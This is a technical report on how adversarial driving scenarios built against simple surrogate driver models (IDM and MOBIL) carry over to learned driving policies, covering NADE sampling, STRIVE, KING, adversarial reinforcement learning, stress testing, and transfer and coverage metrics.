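# Transfer of adversarial driving tests from surrogate driver models to learned driving policies

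## Why driving software is tested against stand-ins

An automated vehicle is a car or truck whose software does some or all of the driving. Someone has to find out how often it will crash before it carries passengers, and again whenever the software changes. Developers and researchers do much of this work in simulation, where the vehicle under test (the automated vehicle, or only its driving software) drives among background vehicles, meaning all other simulated road users. Crashes are very rare if this traffic behaves like real traffic, so testers search for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them.

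To search for dangerous scenarios, a tester needs to predict how the vehicle under test will respond. Many studies use a surrogate for this, a simple driver model (often just a pair of formulas) that stands in for the real software while the tester generates scenarios. The tester then runs the finished scenarios on the real software, which may be a trained neural network that drives quite differently. The network may therefore handle scenarios that made the surrogate crash, and crash in others that the surrogate handled safely.

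### How rare crashes are

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) takes as its human benchmark about one accident per 479,000 miles of highway driving in the United States. One accident is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, so the standard error is half the estimate after four crashes and a tenth after a hundred. The paper repeats an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that showing an automated vehicle to be as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

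Their own simulations show how much driving this takes. They wanted to estimate the crash rate with a relative half-width of 0.3, meaning that half the width of the confidence interval is 30 percent of the estimate. In ordinary simulated traffic, with drives of 400 metres each, a rule-based vehicle needed 4.39 × 10⁷ drives, or about 11 million miles. A second vehicle, trained by reinforcement learning, crashed a third as often and needed 1.41 × 10⁸ drives, or about 35 million miles. Safer vehicles therefore need longer tests, and a new software version may require starting the test again.

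"Ordinary simulated traffic" here means a naturalistic driving environment (NDE), in which simulated vehicles make each manoeuvre as often as drivers do in recorded human driving. Feng and colleagues built theirs from two field programmes at the University of Michigan, keeping only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s on dry roads in daylight. The data included about 14,000 lane changes. Each second, the simulation randomly picks one of 33 manoeuvres for every background vehicle: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The probability of each manoeuvre is based on what human drivers did in a similar position.

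Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, write the crash rate in such an environment as an expectation, with the obvious estimator:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_p[\mathbb{I}_F(X)], \qquad \hat\mu_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}_F(X_i)$$

Here $X$ is a scenario (the states of all the vehicles and the manoeuvres of the background vehicles at each step), $p$ is the naturalistic distribution from which the simulator draws it, and $\mathbb{I}_F$ equals 1 if the scenario ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimator is the number of crashes divided by the number of tests. Nearly every term in the sum is zero. In 2,000 km of simulated human traffic, neither vehicle tested in the study by Feng and colleagues crashed, and neither met a cut-in closer than 1.5 seconds or a background vehicle moving into the same lane at the same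 moment.

An adversarial scenario is a traffic situation in which the background vehicles' manoeuvres are chosen to make the vehicle under test likely to fail. The term comes from machine learning, where an adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a network to make an error. In a driving scenario, the change is to other drivers' behaviour. In one crash that Feng and colleagues show, a background car cuts in, the vehicle under test swerves left to avoid it, and the background car moves back to the left at the same moment.

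Such a scenario must be plausible to be useful, since any driver would hit a car that appeared two metres ahead at motorway speed. It need not involve many vehicles. About 91.5 percent of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018 came from crashes with only one or two vehicles, so a search can interfere with one car at a time and leave most of the traffic alone. A naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE) does this to human-like traffic and records each change so that the tester can correct the crash rate afterwards.

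Whether a cut-in is dangerous depends on how the car behind responds. A tester searching for dangerous cut-ins therefore needs to predict that response for a very large number of candidate manoeuvres, but the real software is usually a black box to anyone outside the company that wrote it. Testers use a surrogate driver model instead, and two formulas from traffic engineering are popular choices.

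### The two formulas

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from three quantities: its speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, give it as

$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

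The parameters set the driving style. $v_0$ is the desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ the comfortable braking rate, $T$ the desired time gap (or headway) to the car ahead, and $s_0$ the distance kept at a standstill. The exponent $\delta$, usually 4, controls how quickly acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. $s^*$ is the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing on the one ahead. On an empty road, the last term of the first equation vanishes and the car accelerates towards $v_0$. When the real gap falls well below the desired one, that term dominates and the car brakes, with the term growing as the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the real gap.

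The squared term also explains the model's reputation for never crashing. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, analyse the approach to a stationary obstacle. The constant braking that would just avoid contact is $b_k = v^2/(2s)$, and the IDM brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$. The car therefore brakes less than $b_k$ when $b_k$ is below the comfortable deceleration $b$, and more than $b_k$ in an emergency, when $b_k$ is above $b$. In both cases the deceleration moves towards $b$. The formula includes no reaction time and no limit on how hard a car can brake.

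For lane changes the usual companion is MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". It consists of two inequalities, and the accelerations in them come from a car-following model such as the IDM. In the notation of *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), the safety condition is

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\tilde a_n$ is the acceleration of the new follower (the car that would end up behind the lane-changer) after the change, and $b_{\text{safe}}$ is the hardest braking that the lane-changer may impose on it. The incentive condition is

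$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\left[(\tilde a_n - a_n)+(\tilde a_o - a_o)\right] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

Here $a_c$ is the acceleration of the car changing lanes, $a_n$ that of its new follower and $a_o$ that of its old follower. A tilde marks the value after the change. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ stops cars from changing lanes for a trivial gain. The politeness factor $p$ is the weight the driver gives to the followers' gains and losses, which is zero at $p = 0$ and equal to the weight of the driver's own at $p = 1$. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, put $b_{\text{safe}}$ at about 4 m/s². They also point out that the safety condition prevents all crashes from lane changes, as long as the underlying car-following model is itself crash-free.

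### One cut-in

Suppose the IDM is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a desired speed of 33.3 m/s. Another car moves into its lane 15 m ahead, travelling 5 m/s slower. Take $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4, all ordinary values: the web page *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* gives 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² as realistic for $a$ and about 2 m/s² for $b$. The desired gap is then

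$$s^* = 2 + 30\times1.5 + \frac{30\times5}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 100 \text{ m}$$

and the acceleration is

$$\dot v \approx 1 - 1\times0.66 - 1\times\left(\frac{100}{15}\right)^2 \approx -44 \text{ m/s}^2$$

No car can brake this hard, so any usable version of the model needs a cap on its braking, which whoever builds the simulation has to choose. Kesting and colleagues take 8 m/s² as the physical limit in their 2009 simulations.

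The cap hardly matters in this cut-in, because a constant deceleration of $\Delta v^2/(2s)$, or 0.8 m/s², is enough to avoid contact if the other car holds its speed. The formula gives about fifty times that because it allows for the car ahead suddenly braking hard. Kesting and colleagues regard this as a flaw and give a milder example. When a car merged 10 m ahead at the same speed of 80 km/h, the IDM braked at the full 8 m/s², while their modified model, which assumes that the leader will keep its current acceleration for the next few seconds, never exceeded 2 m/s².

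If the car cutting in also brakes at 4 m/s² as it arrives, the hardest braking available to a background vehicle in the highway simulation by Feng and colleagues, the car behind must brake at about 4.8 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the rear car's braking is capped at 8 m/s², the closing speed drops to zero after 1.25 seconds, with about 12 m still between the cars. With a cap of 4 m/s², both cars slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 5 m/s and they collide after 3 seconds. The scenario and formula are the same in both runs, but a search using the 4 m/s² cap will record this cut-in as a crash, while one using the 8 m/s² cap will discard it.

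The drivers in these models are rational and avoid collisions by design. Collisions can still happen in simulation, through unstable models or for kinematic reasons, but Kesting and colleagues write in a footnote to their 2008 article that these lack "explanatory or predictive power". They were writing about traffic-flow research, where crashes are unwanted, whereas adversarial testing deliberately looks for crashes in the surrogate. Those crashes can still help identify situations with little room for error, but exactly where a near miss becomes a crash depends a good deal on the cap.

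### How learned policies differ

A learned policy is driving software whose decisions come from a trained network. In reinforcement learning, the network drives in simulation and learns from rewards for progress and safety, as the second vehicle of Feng and colleagues did. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that most learned planners used imitation, forecasting the path a human would have driven and then following it. Some networks receive a structured description of the scene, such as a bird's-eye grid with the position of every vehicle, while end-to-end policies work directly from camera images or laser scans. Hybrids, such as a learned planner behind a rule-based safety filter, probably share more of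 their failures with rule-based drivers than purely learned policies do.

The simplest way a learned policy can differ from the IDM is in its timing. The IDM responds to a cut-in instantly, but a network working from images must first detect that the car is moving over. Suppose the network holds its speed for one second in the cut-in above, while the other car brakes at 4 m/s². The gap is then down to 8 m and the closing speed is up to 9 m/s. Avoiding contact now takes braking of about 9 m/s², more than the car's maximum of 8 m/s², so the network crashes in a scenario that the rule with the generous cap handles safely. But a network that had learned to ease off when a neighbouring car drifts towards the lane marking might stay safe even where the rule with the tight cap crashes, so the mismatch can run in either direction.

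Lane choice is harder to predict. The IDM on its own never steers, and a MOBIL driver changes lane only when both inequalities hold. A network may swerve out of a closing gap or choose a lane without following any explicit rule. Either move can lead to collisions that the surrogate could not have had.

Learned planners can also fail in unfamiliar states. An imitation policy learns from positions that human drivers reached. A small error puts the car somewhere slightly unusual, where the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors build up. Dauner and colleagues show a learned planner drifting until it leaves the road in nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. On a scale of 0 to 100, the planner scored 86 for forecasting the human path and the IDM scored 38. When each had to drive among traffic that reacted to it, the learned planner scored 54 and the IDM 77. Giving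 a stripped-down version of the planner its own recent motion as an extra input improved its forecasts (from 69 to 72) but worsened its driving (from 51 to 38). These planners date from 2023 and the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the kind of failure matters for testing. In nuPlan the IDM is built to follow the centre line of a lane, so it cannot wander off the road, and a search for the IDM's crashes is not directed towards the situations in which a network would.

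A learned driving policy can be safer than a rule-based one. In the highway study by Feng and colleagues, the learned vehicle followed other cars more closely than the one built from IDM and MOBIL, and by that measure looked more aggressive. But it went 1.54 million miles between crashes, compared with 513,000 for the rule-based vehicle.

### Two seats for the same model

A rule-based driver can control the vehicle under test or the traffic around it. The IDM does both in nuPlan, where Dauner and colleagues test it as a planner and the simulator's reactive mode uses it to drive all the other vehicles. In the non-reactive mode, those vehicles replay their recorded paths. The choice of traffic affects the score even when the vehicle under test does the same thing. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scored 94 among replayed vehicles and 80 among IDM vehicles, presumably because the IDM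 vehicles were no longer where they had been during the human's drive.

A driving rule influences which scenarios the search finds when it controls the vehicle under test, but it limits which scenarios can occur at all when it controls the surrounding traffic. In the worked cut-in, a background car obeying MOBIL with $b_{\text{safe}}$ = 4 m/s² would never have made the lane change, because the IDM's response for the car behind is −44 m/s². At those speeds it would have waited for a gap of about 48 m. Traffic made of such drivers is too cautious to be much of a test. Feng and colleagues had a different objection. When they filled a simulated highway with standard driver models, including the IDM, the speeds and gaps were unnatural, which they attributed to the models' lack of randomness and flexibility. They drew their background manoeuvres from human data and kept IDM and MOBIL for the surrogate.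 Whether any simulated traffic is realistic enough has to be checked separately. They also used IDM and MOBIL in one of their two test vehicles. Good results on that vehicle are weak evidence about transfer because it closely resembled the surrogate, so the learned vehicle is the more informative case.

In this report, "surrogate" always means a driver model that takes the place of the vehicle under test. In simulation research, the word can also mean a statistical model, fitted to past test results, that predicts a scenario's outcome from its settings, such as the initial gap and closing speed, without running the simulation.

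A tester who wants to judge a learned policy using scenarios built against a surrogate has three questions to answer. First, do scenarios that crash the surrogate also crash the policy, and do they include the crashes peculiar to the policy? Second, how much does the measured crash rate depend on the surrogate as well as the policy? Yang and colleagues warn that the test may underestimate the crash rate when the surrogate's unsafe states do not cover those of the vehicle under test, so a low rate can mean that the policy is safe or that the scenarios missed its failures. Third, is the test environment valid, with background vehicles that behave as human drivers do and a simulator that moves cars as real roads and tyres would?

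## Building adversarial scenarios against a rule-based driver model

In a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), the traffic simulator checks every second whether any background vehicle could make a manoeuvre that is both plausible and dangerous to the vehicle under test. If one could, the simulator makes that background vehicle more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre during that second. Feng and colleagues calculate the danger with their IDM and MOBIL surrogate.

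### One second in a NADE

Building the scenarios starts with the manoeuvre challenge, which is the probability that a given manoeuvre by a background vehicle ends in a crash with the vehicle under test. For a background car driving ahead of the surrogate in the same lane, this probability was estimated by reinforcement learning. The state consists of the background car's speed, the gap and the speed difference, and the action is the background car's acceleration. The reward is 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe ending, so the expected reward after an action equals the probability of a crash. Learning these values took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

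The calculation for lane changes reuses the same values. Suppose a background car is in the lane to the left of the vehicle under test. It can stay there or move right, while the vehicle under test can move left, stay or move right, which makes six combinations. Only two of them leave one car following the other in the same lane: the background car moves right while the vehicle under test stays, or the vehicle under test moves left while the background car stays. The program looks up the crash probability for each of these and averages over the surrogate's possible responses:

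$$P(A_i\mid s,u_i)\approx\sum_{u_0}P(u_0\mid s)\,P(S_i\mid s,u_i,u_0)$$

Here $s$ is the traffic state, $u_i$ is the manoeuvre of background vehicle $i$, and $u_0$ is the response to it. The event $A_i$ is a crash between vehicle $i$ and the vehicle under test, and $S_i$ is a crash between vehicle $i$ and the surrogate. Both factors on the right come from the surrogate, so an error in its choice of response or its ability to avoid the crash directly affects the estimate.

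The program then multiplies the challenge by how often humans make the manoeuvre in that position. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality, $V(u_i\mid s)=P(u_i\mid s)\,P(A_i\mid s,u_i)$. A lethal manoeuvre that no human makes scores zero, and so does a common harmless one. Adding up the criticality of all of a vehicle's manoeuvres gives a total $C_i$, and the program picks the vehicle with the largest total, provided it exceeds a threshold (zero, for instance). Every other vehicle goes on behaving naturally. The chosen vehicle $c$ draws its manoeuvre from a mixture:

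$$q(u_c\mid s)=\varepsilon\,P(u_c\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u_c\mid s)}{C_c(s)}$$

With probability $\varepsilon$ the car behaves naturally, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to that manoeuvre's criticality. The following example uses made-up numbers and gives the car three manoeuvres instead of the real 33.

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Challenge | Criticality | Share of criticality | Sampling probability, ε = 0.5 |
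|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.494 |
| Brake hard | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1/3 | 0.172 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 2/3 | 0.334 |

Hard braking is ten times as common as cutting in but a twentieth as dangerous, so its criticality is half as high. The cut-in now happens one time in three instead of one in a thousand. The program records the ratio of the two probabilities, about 0.003, as an importance weight that later scales any resulting crash back to its natural frequency.

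The natural share $\varepsilon$ is included because the surrogate may be wrong. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the program would sample the cut-in with probability 0.60, which saves time if the surrogate is accurate. But a manoeuvre with zero challenge keeps only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of its natural frequency whenever the program has chosen the vehicle that would perform it. If the surrogate copes with a manoeuvre and the learned policy does not, the NADE will produce it less often at those moments than ordinary traffic would. Feng and colleagues recommend $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 as a compromise.

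The adversarial scenarios changed only five to seven manoeuvres per mile, out of roughly 350 to 380 that nearby vehicles made. Each second, the program starts from the actual position of the vehicle under test, so the traffic reacts to the policy being tested, but the program still uses the surrogate to judge the danger.

### Optimising the paths of other vehicles

A tester can also start from a harmless scene and alter the traffic until the driver crashes. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, by Rempe, Philion and colleagues, presents a method for this called STRIVE. It takes eight-second clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, and alters only the last six seconds. A neural network trained on the same recordings converts each vehicle's latent vector, a short list of numbers, into a path. Vectors that are probable under the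 trained network produce ordinary driving.

The optimiser adjusts the vectors of all the background vehicles at once until one of them hits the planner's vehicle. It penalises improbable vectors but relaxes the penalty for whichever vehicle is closest to colliding. The recordings contain no crashes, and the team had difficulty producing any under a large penalty.

Rempe and colleagues attacked two planners. One repeats the recorded car's path. The other is a rule-based planner that follows a map of the lanes, replans five times a second and cannot change lanes. The optimiser needs gradients, which a planner may not provide, so the traffic network includes its own imitation of the planner. On each round, the program runs the planner itself through the altered traffic and refits the imitation to the resulting path. By the end, the imitation of the rule-based planner was off by about 1.2 m,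 for a car 4.1 m long. That imitation stands in for a planner that Rempe and colleagues already offer as a proxy for a real one.

The rule-based planner crashed in 27.4 percent of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2 percent of the originals. Head-on collisions were the most common type across the two planners. Rempe and colleagues attribute this to one planner's inability to react and the other's inability to change lanes. A learned policy that can swerve would probably avoid many of these collisions. The planner reacts to traffic during the search, but the finished scenario consists of fixed six-second paths that replay identically for any other driver.

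A tester who can run the learned policy itself does not need an imitation of the planner. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues attack two policies trained by imitation: AIM-BEV, which plans from a bird's-eye grid, and TransFuser, which uses a camera and laser scans. They optimise the steering and acceleration of up to four background cars at each of 80 time steps, or 640 numbers for four cars. The objective they minimise falls as the nearest background car gets closer to the vehicle under test, and rises if the background cars leave the road or come too close to one another.

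KING uses a stand-in for the physics of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that supplies no gradients. The stand-in is a bicycle model, which reduces a car to a front and a rear wheel and calculates its next position from its speed and steering. Its gradients show how each earlier action of a background car would have changed the distance to the vehicle under test. They leave out how the policy would have changed its own driving in response, but including this did not help. With equal computing time, KING caused AIM-BEV to crash in 82.5 percent of the starting scenes, compared with 79.2 percent when the gradients included the policy's response and 68.3 percent for the best search without gradients. The policy reacts freely each time the program simulates a scene, but once the optimisation ends, the background cars' paths are fixed, as in STRIVE.

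### Training an adversary to cause crashes

A background car can be controlled by a learned policy that is rewarded when other vehicles crash. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) trains several such adversaries to make a rule-based driver fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) attacks a driver model that combines adaptive cruise control with MOBIL and is closely related to the surrogate in the NADE. (In engineering, "falsification" means searching for counter-examples to a safety requirement.) The adversary drives ahead of the victims, reads laser scans and controls its own throttle and steering. It earns its main reward when two of the victims come within an unsafe distance of each other while it stays safe, and smaller rewards for speed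 and forward progress.

Chang and colleagues compared the learned adversary with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples scenarios from a template and shifts the sampling towards those that came closest to failure. On a multi-lane highway, the learned adversary found about 155 failures per thousand simulations and cross-entropy about 118. When the victims followed one another in a single lane, the learned adversary found 104 and cross-entropy 528. The learned adversary's simulations took longer, 7.2 seconds each on the highway compared with 2.2, so even there cross-entropy found about two and a half times as many failures per second of computing. Chang and colleagues say that the learned adversary's failures are more realistic, which they measure by divergence from a non-adversarial driver. The learned adversary diverged less in both settings, but the difference was much smaller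 than the spread between the four runs.

The trained adversary chooses each action from its latest laser scan, so it would react to a new vehicle placed behind it, but with behavior it learned against cruise control. All the victims in the study were rule-based, so it is unknown whether that behavior would work against a neural network.

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden trained a lead car directly against two learned followers, one taught by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. In 50,000 five-minute episodes against each, the imitation policy crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning policy crashed 16 times. Neither had crashed in ten hours of hand-designed tests, where the imitation policy had looked safer. The imitation policy's flaw was that it sped up whenever its gap exceeded the two-second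 target, even when it was closing fast on a braking car. The IDM cannot make this mistake because its desired gap grows with the closing speed, so a search for the IDM's crashes would not have exposed it.

### Looking for the most likely crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way in which the vehicle can crash. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 25 miles per hour. The car follows a modified IDM that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. At each time step the search sets the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of where they are and how fast they are moving. The reward is

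$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if there is a crash}\\ -10000-1000\,d & \text{if time runs out without one}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance between car and pedestrian, and $M$ measures how far the chosen accelerations and errors lie from their averages, scaled by how much each normally varies. A crash costs nothing and each unusual action costs a little, so the best score goes to the crash that needs the least unusual behaviour. The term in $d$ rewards early failed attempts for at least getting close.

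Koren and colleagues acknowledge that "most likely" depends here on a crude model of pedestrians, in which they walk at a steady pace on average and ignore the car. They also acknowledge that their IDM is unsafe because it does not react to pedestrians until they are in the road. The search found crashes by sending people quickly off the kerb. A learned policy that slows for people on the pavement would not share this weakness.

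The search produces a fixed sequence of accelerations and measurement errors, which a tester can replay against another car. The measurement errors are harder to transfer, because the search adds them to the numbers that give the IDM each pedestrian's position and speed. A policy that works from camera images has no such input, so the tester would have to leave the errors out or find a change to the image with the same effect. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) later removed the need to read the simulator's internal state and to run a new search for every starting position, which makes the method easier to use on closed software.

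### Settings that affect transfer

In the previous section's cut-in, whether the surrogate crashed depended on its braking limit. In a NADE, a limit of 8 m/s² would give that cut-in a challenge of zero, and a limit of 4 m/s² would make it a priority. It seems better to set the limit too low than too high, since testing a scenario that turns out to be harmless to the learned policy only wastes a simulation, while a limit that is too high may stop the search from producing a scenario that the policy would fail.

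Randomness in the surrogate has a similar effect. Feng and colleagues randomized MOBIL's lane changes to allow for their uncertainty about the vehicle under test. Suppose the cut-in has a challenge of 0.2 in the table because the surrogate brakes safely in its lane four times out of five and otherwise swerves, clipping the car that has cut in. A deterministic surrogate that always brakes in its lane would give the cut-in a challenge of zero. Hard braking would then have all the criticality, and the probability of sampling the cut-in would drop from 0.33 to 0.0005, even though a network under test may well swerve.

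Driving style matters most when the background cars replay fixed trajectories. Suppose a car is set to cut in 15 m ahead of the surrogate. A policy that has driven 1 m/s more slowly for the previous ten seconds will meet it at 25 m. A policy that has driven 2 m/s faster will be alongside when the car moves over, and the resulting crash is weak evidence of how well it drives, because a human in the other car would have looked first. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure that is tied even more closely to one drive. The procedure first records how a driver (the IDM, a rule-based expert or a policy trained by reinforcement learning) handles the unaltered scene, then designs the attack around that recorded path.

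Such scenarios can stop causing crashes when the driver model is retrained or retuned. Hanselmann and colleagues held out a set of KING scenarios, all of which had made AIM-BEV crash, and trained the network further on ordinary traffic only. It then crashed in 57 percent of them. Hanselmann's group had expected a drop, since with fixed paths a change in overall driving style can be enough to avoid a crash. If the outcome differs between two versions of one network in 43 percent of the scenarios, it may differ between an IDM and a network in more. Retuning had a smaller effect on the rule-based planner of Rempe and colleagues. New settings chosen using generated crashes cut its collision rate on other generated crashes from 68.6 to 51.4 percent but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6 to 6.0 percent.

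A NADE is less exposed to this problem because it recalculates the danger every second from the policy's actual position and speed. The surrogate then only needs to predict what happens next correctly, not the whole drive up to that point.

The human driving data also limit what the background traffic can do. A manoeuvre missing from the recordings has a natural probability of zero and therefore zero criticality, so the NADE will never produce it, however dangerous it is. It is less clear whether the surrogate should also be fitted to human data, since the surrogate stands in for software that may not drive like a human. Feng and colleagues suggest using test results from earlier versions of the same software instead. Whichever data are used, fitting only adjusts the surrogate's parameters. An IDM fitted to human drivers will follow at more human distances, but it will still brake without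 delay and never swerve.

### Removing crashes that no driver could avoid

An unconstrained adversary will often ram the vehicle under test. *An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model* (2025) notes that too much emphasis on causing crashes produces cars that drive into the vehicle from all directions, while too much emphasis on realism produces traffic with hardly any dangerous moments. One remedy is to change the adversary's reward, which is usually the negative of the victim's. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) adds a term for obeying traffic rules. For the same purpose, the lead-car studies above limit the adversary's acceleration and require it to stay safe.

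Fault is another possible criterion. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing mostly produced crashes for which the car was not to blame, such as a pedestrian walking into its side as it passed. They brought in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper responses. For a car at speed $v_1$ behind another at $v_2$, the safe distance is

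$$d=v_1\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_1+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ the most the rear car may accelerate during it, $b_{\min}$ the least it must brake afterwards, and $b_{\max}$ the hardest the front car can brake. The car behaves improperly if the situation is dangerous, both lengthwise and sideways, and it does not respond as the rules require. A crash now counted as a success for the search only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time. With this change, the car was at fault for some of the time in every crash found, and in most of them for over a quarter of the time steps. One was a plain failure to stop for a pedestrian, caused by sensor error.

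The verdict depends on the assumed response time, which Corso and colleagues set to zero because the IDM reacts instantly. With their values for acceleration and braking, a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs a gap of 20 m. If the response time is one second, it needs 55 m. A gap of 40 m is therefore safe for the surrogate but dangerous for a network that takes a second to respond. A tester who reuses the surrogate's fault labels for such a network will mislabel some cases.

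A more direct filter checks whether the planner could have avoided the crash. In STRIVE, a second optimisation holds the background paths roughly in place and searches for a path that would have let the planner escape. It found one for 86.8 percent of the rule-based planner's crashes, and Rempe and colleagues discard the rest. Hanselmann and colleagues gave their scenarios to a rule-based expert with direct access to the simulator's state, and the expert failed to solve around 20 percent of them. *SaFeR* (2026), which tests a learned planner, builds a feasibility constraint into the generator. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), whose surrogate imitates a learned planner, computes the escape path with the greatest clearance and uses it as training data.

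None of these filters gives an exact answer. Failing to find an escape does not prove that there was none, and the rule-based expert crashed in 3.7 percent of Hanselmann and colleagues' hand-made intersection scenarios. A search may also find an escape by using information that no driver would have. STRIVE's optimiser has access to every car's position over the next six seconds, so some of the crashes it classes as avoidable would be unavoidable for any driver without that information.

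A tester who doesn't filter out unavoidable crashes will get a misleading transfer rate, which is the share of scenarios crashing the surrogate that also crash the learned policy. An unavoidable crash transfers to every policy, however well it drives. If a fifth of the scenarios are unavoidable and the policy crashes in 40 percent of the others, the transfer rate is 52 percent, 12 points higher than it would be with the unavoidable scenarios removed.

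A crash rate, however, must include unavoidable crashes, because some occur in real traffic and are counted in the human accident rate used as the benchmark. The NADE therefore doesn't filter them out, and Feng and colleagues count every collision, including those in which a background car rear-ends the vehicle under test.

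## Running the scenarios on a learned policy: which failures carry over

A transfer experiment keeps the scenarios fixed and changes the driver. The tester collects scenarios in which the surrogate crashed, runs the learned policy in each one, and counts how often it crashes too. Interpreting that count requires two comparisons. The first is with the same scenes before the adversarial search altered them. If the policy crashes in 30 percent of the altered scenes but only 1 percent of the originals, the search has found real danger, whereas a 30 percent crash rate in both means it has added nothing. The second comparison is with scenarios built against the learned policy directly. If those make the policy crash 35 percent of the time, the surrogate's 30 percent is nearly as good, but if they make it crash 90 percent of the time, testing with the surrogate misses most of the failures that a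 direct search can find.

Scenarios can stay fixed in several ways. Background cars may replay set paths, as in STRIVE and KING, or follow a script with a trigger, such as braking once the vehicle under test comes within 10 m. A trained adversary may also drive them with its network frozen, so that it reacts to the learned policy using what it learned against the surrogate. If the tester retrains the adversary against the learned policy, the run becomes a direct attack and gives no information about the surrogate.

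### Transfer rate and failure coverage

Suppose a tester has 1,000 altered scenes and runs both drivers in all of them. The numbers here are made up.

| | Policy crashes | Policy is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate crashes | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Surrogate is safe | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The policy crashed in 90 of the 300 scenes that crashed the surrogate, a transfer rate of 30 percent. It crashed in 5 percent of the 700 scenes that the surrogate handled safely, so a scene was six times as likely to crash the policy if it had crashed the surrogate. A tester with time for only 300 runs would do better to run the surrogate's crashes, which contain 90 policy failures, than 300 scenes picked at random, which would contain about 38.

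Failure coverage is the share of the policy's failures that occur in scenes where the surrogate also fails. The policy failed in 125 scenes and the surrogate failed in 90 of those, so coverage is 72 percent. A tester who saves only the surrogate's crashes never runs the policy on scenes the surrogate passed, and so misses the other 28 percent of the policy's failures and cannot tell how many were missed.

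With $S$ for a crash of the surrogate and $L$ for a crash of the learned policy, the two rates are linked by Bayes' rule:

$$\underbrace{P(S\mid L)}_{\text{coverage}}=\underbrace{P(L\mid S)}_{\text{transfer rate}}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(L)}$$

In the table, coverage is 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.125 = 0.72. One rate can be high while the other is low. A surrogate that crashed in all 1,000 scenes would have a coverage of 100 percent but a transfer rate of 12.5 percent, which is no better than having no surrogate. If a surrogate crashed in only ten scenes and the policy also crashed in all ten, the transfer rate would be 100 percent and the coverage 8 percent.

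Swapping the roles of the two drivers also swaps the transfer rate and the coverage. If the learned policy were the surrogate and the old surrogate were the vehicle under test, the transfer rate would be 90 out of 125, or 72 percent. A study that measures transfer in both directions over the same scenes therefore also measures coverage.

Coverage also depends on which scenes are in the pool. Suppose the tester adds 70,000 ordinary scenes, the surrogate passes all of them, and the policy crashes in one in a thousand. That adds 70 failures, so coverage drops from 72 to 46 percent while the transfer rate stays at 30 percent. Coverage measured only on dangerous scenes can therefore be much higher than coverage for driving as a whole.

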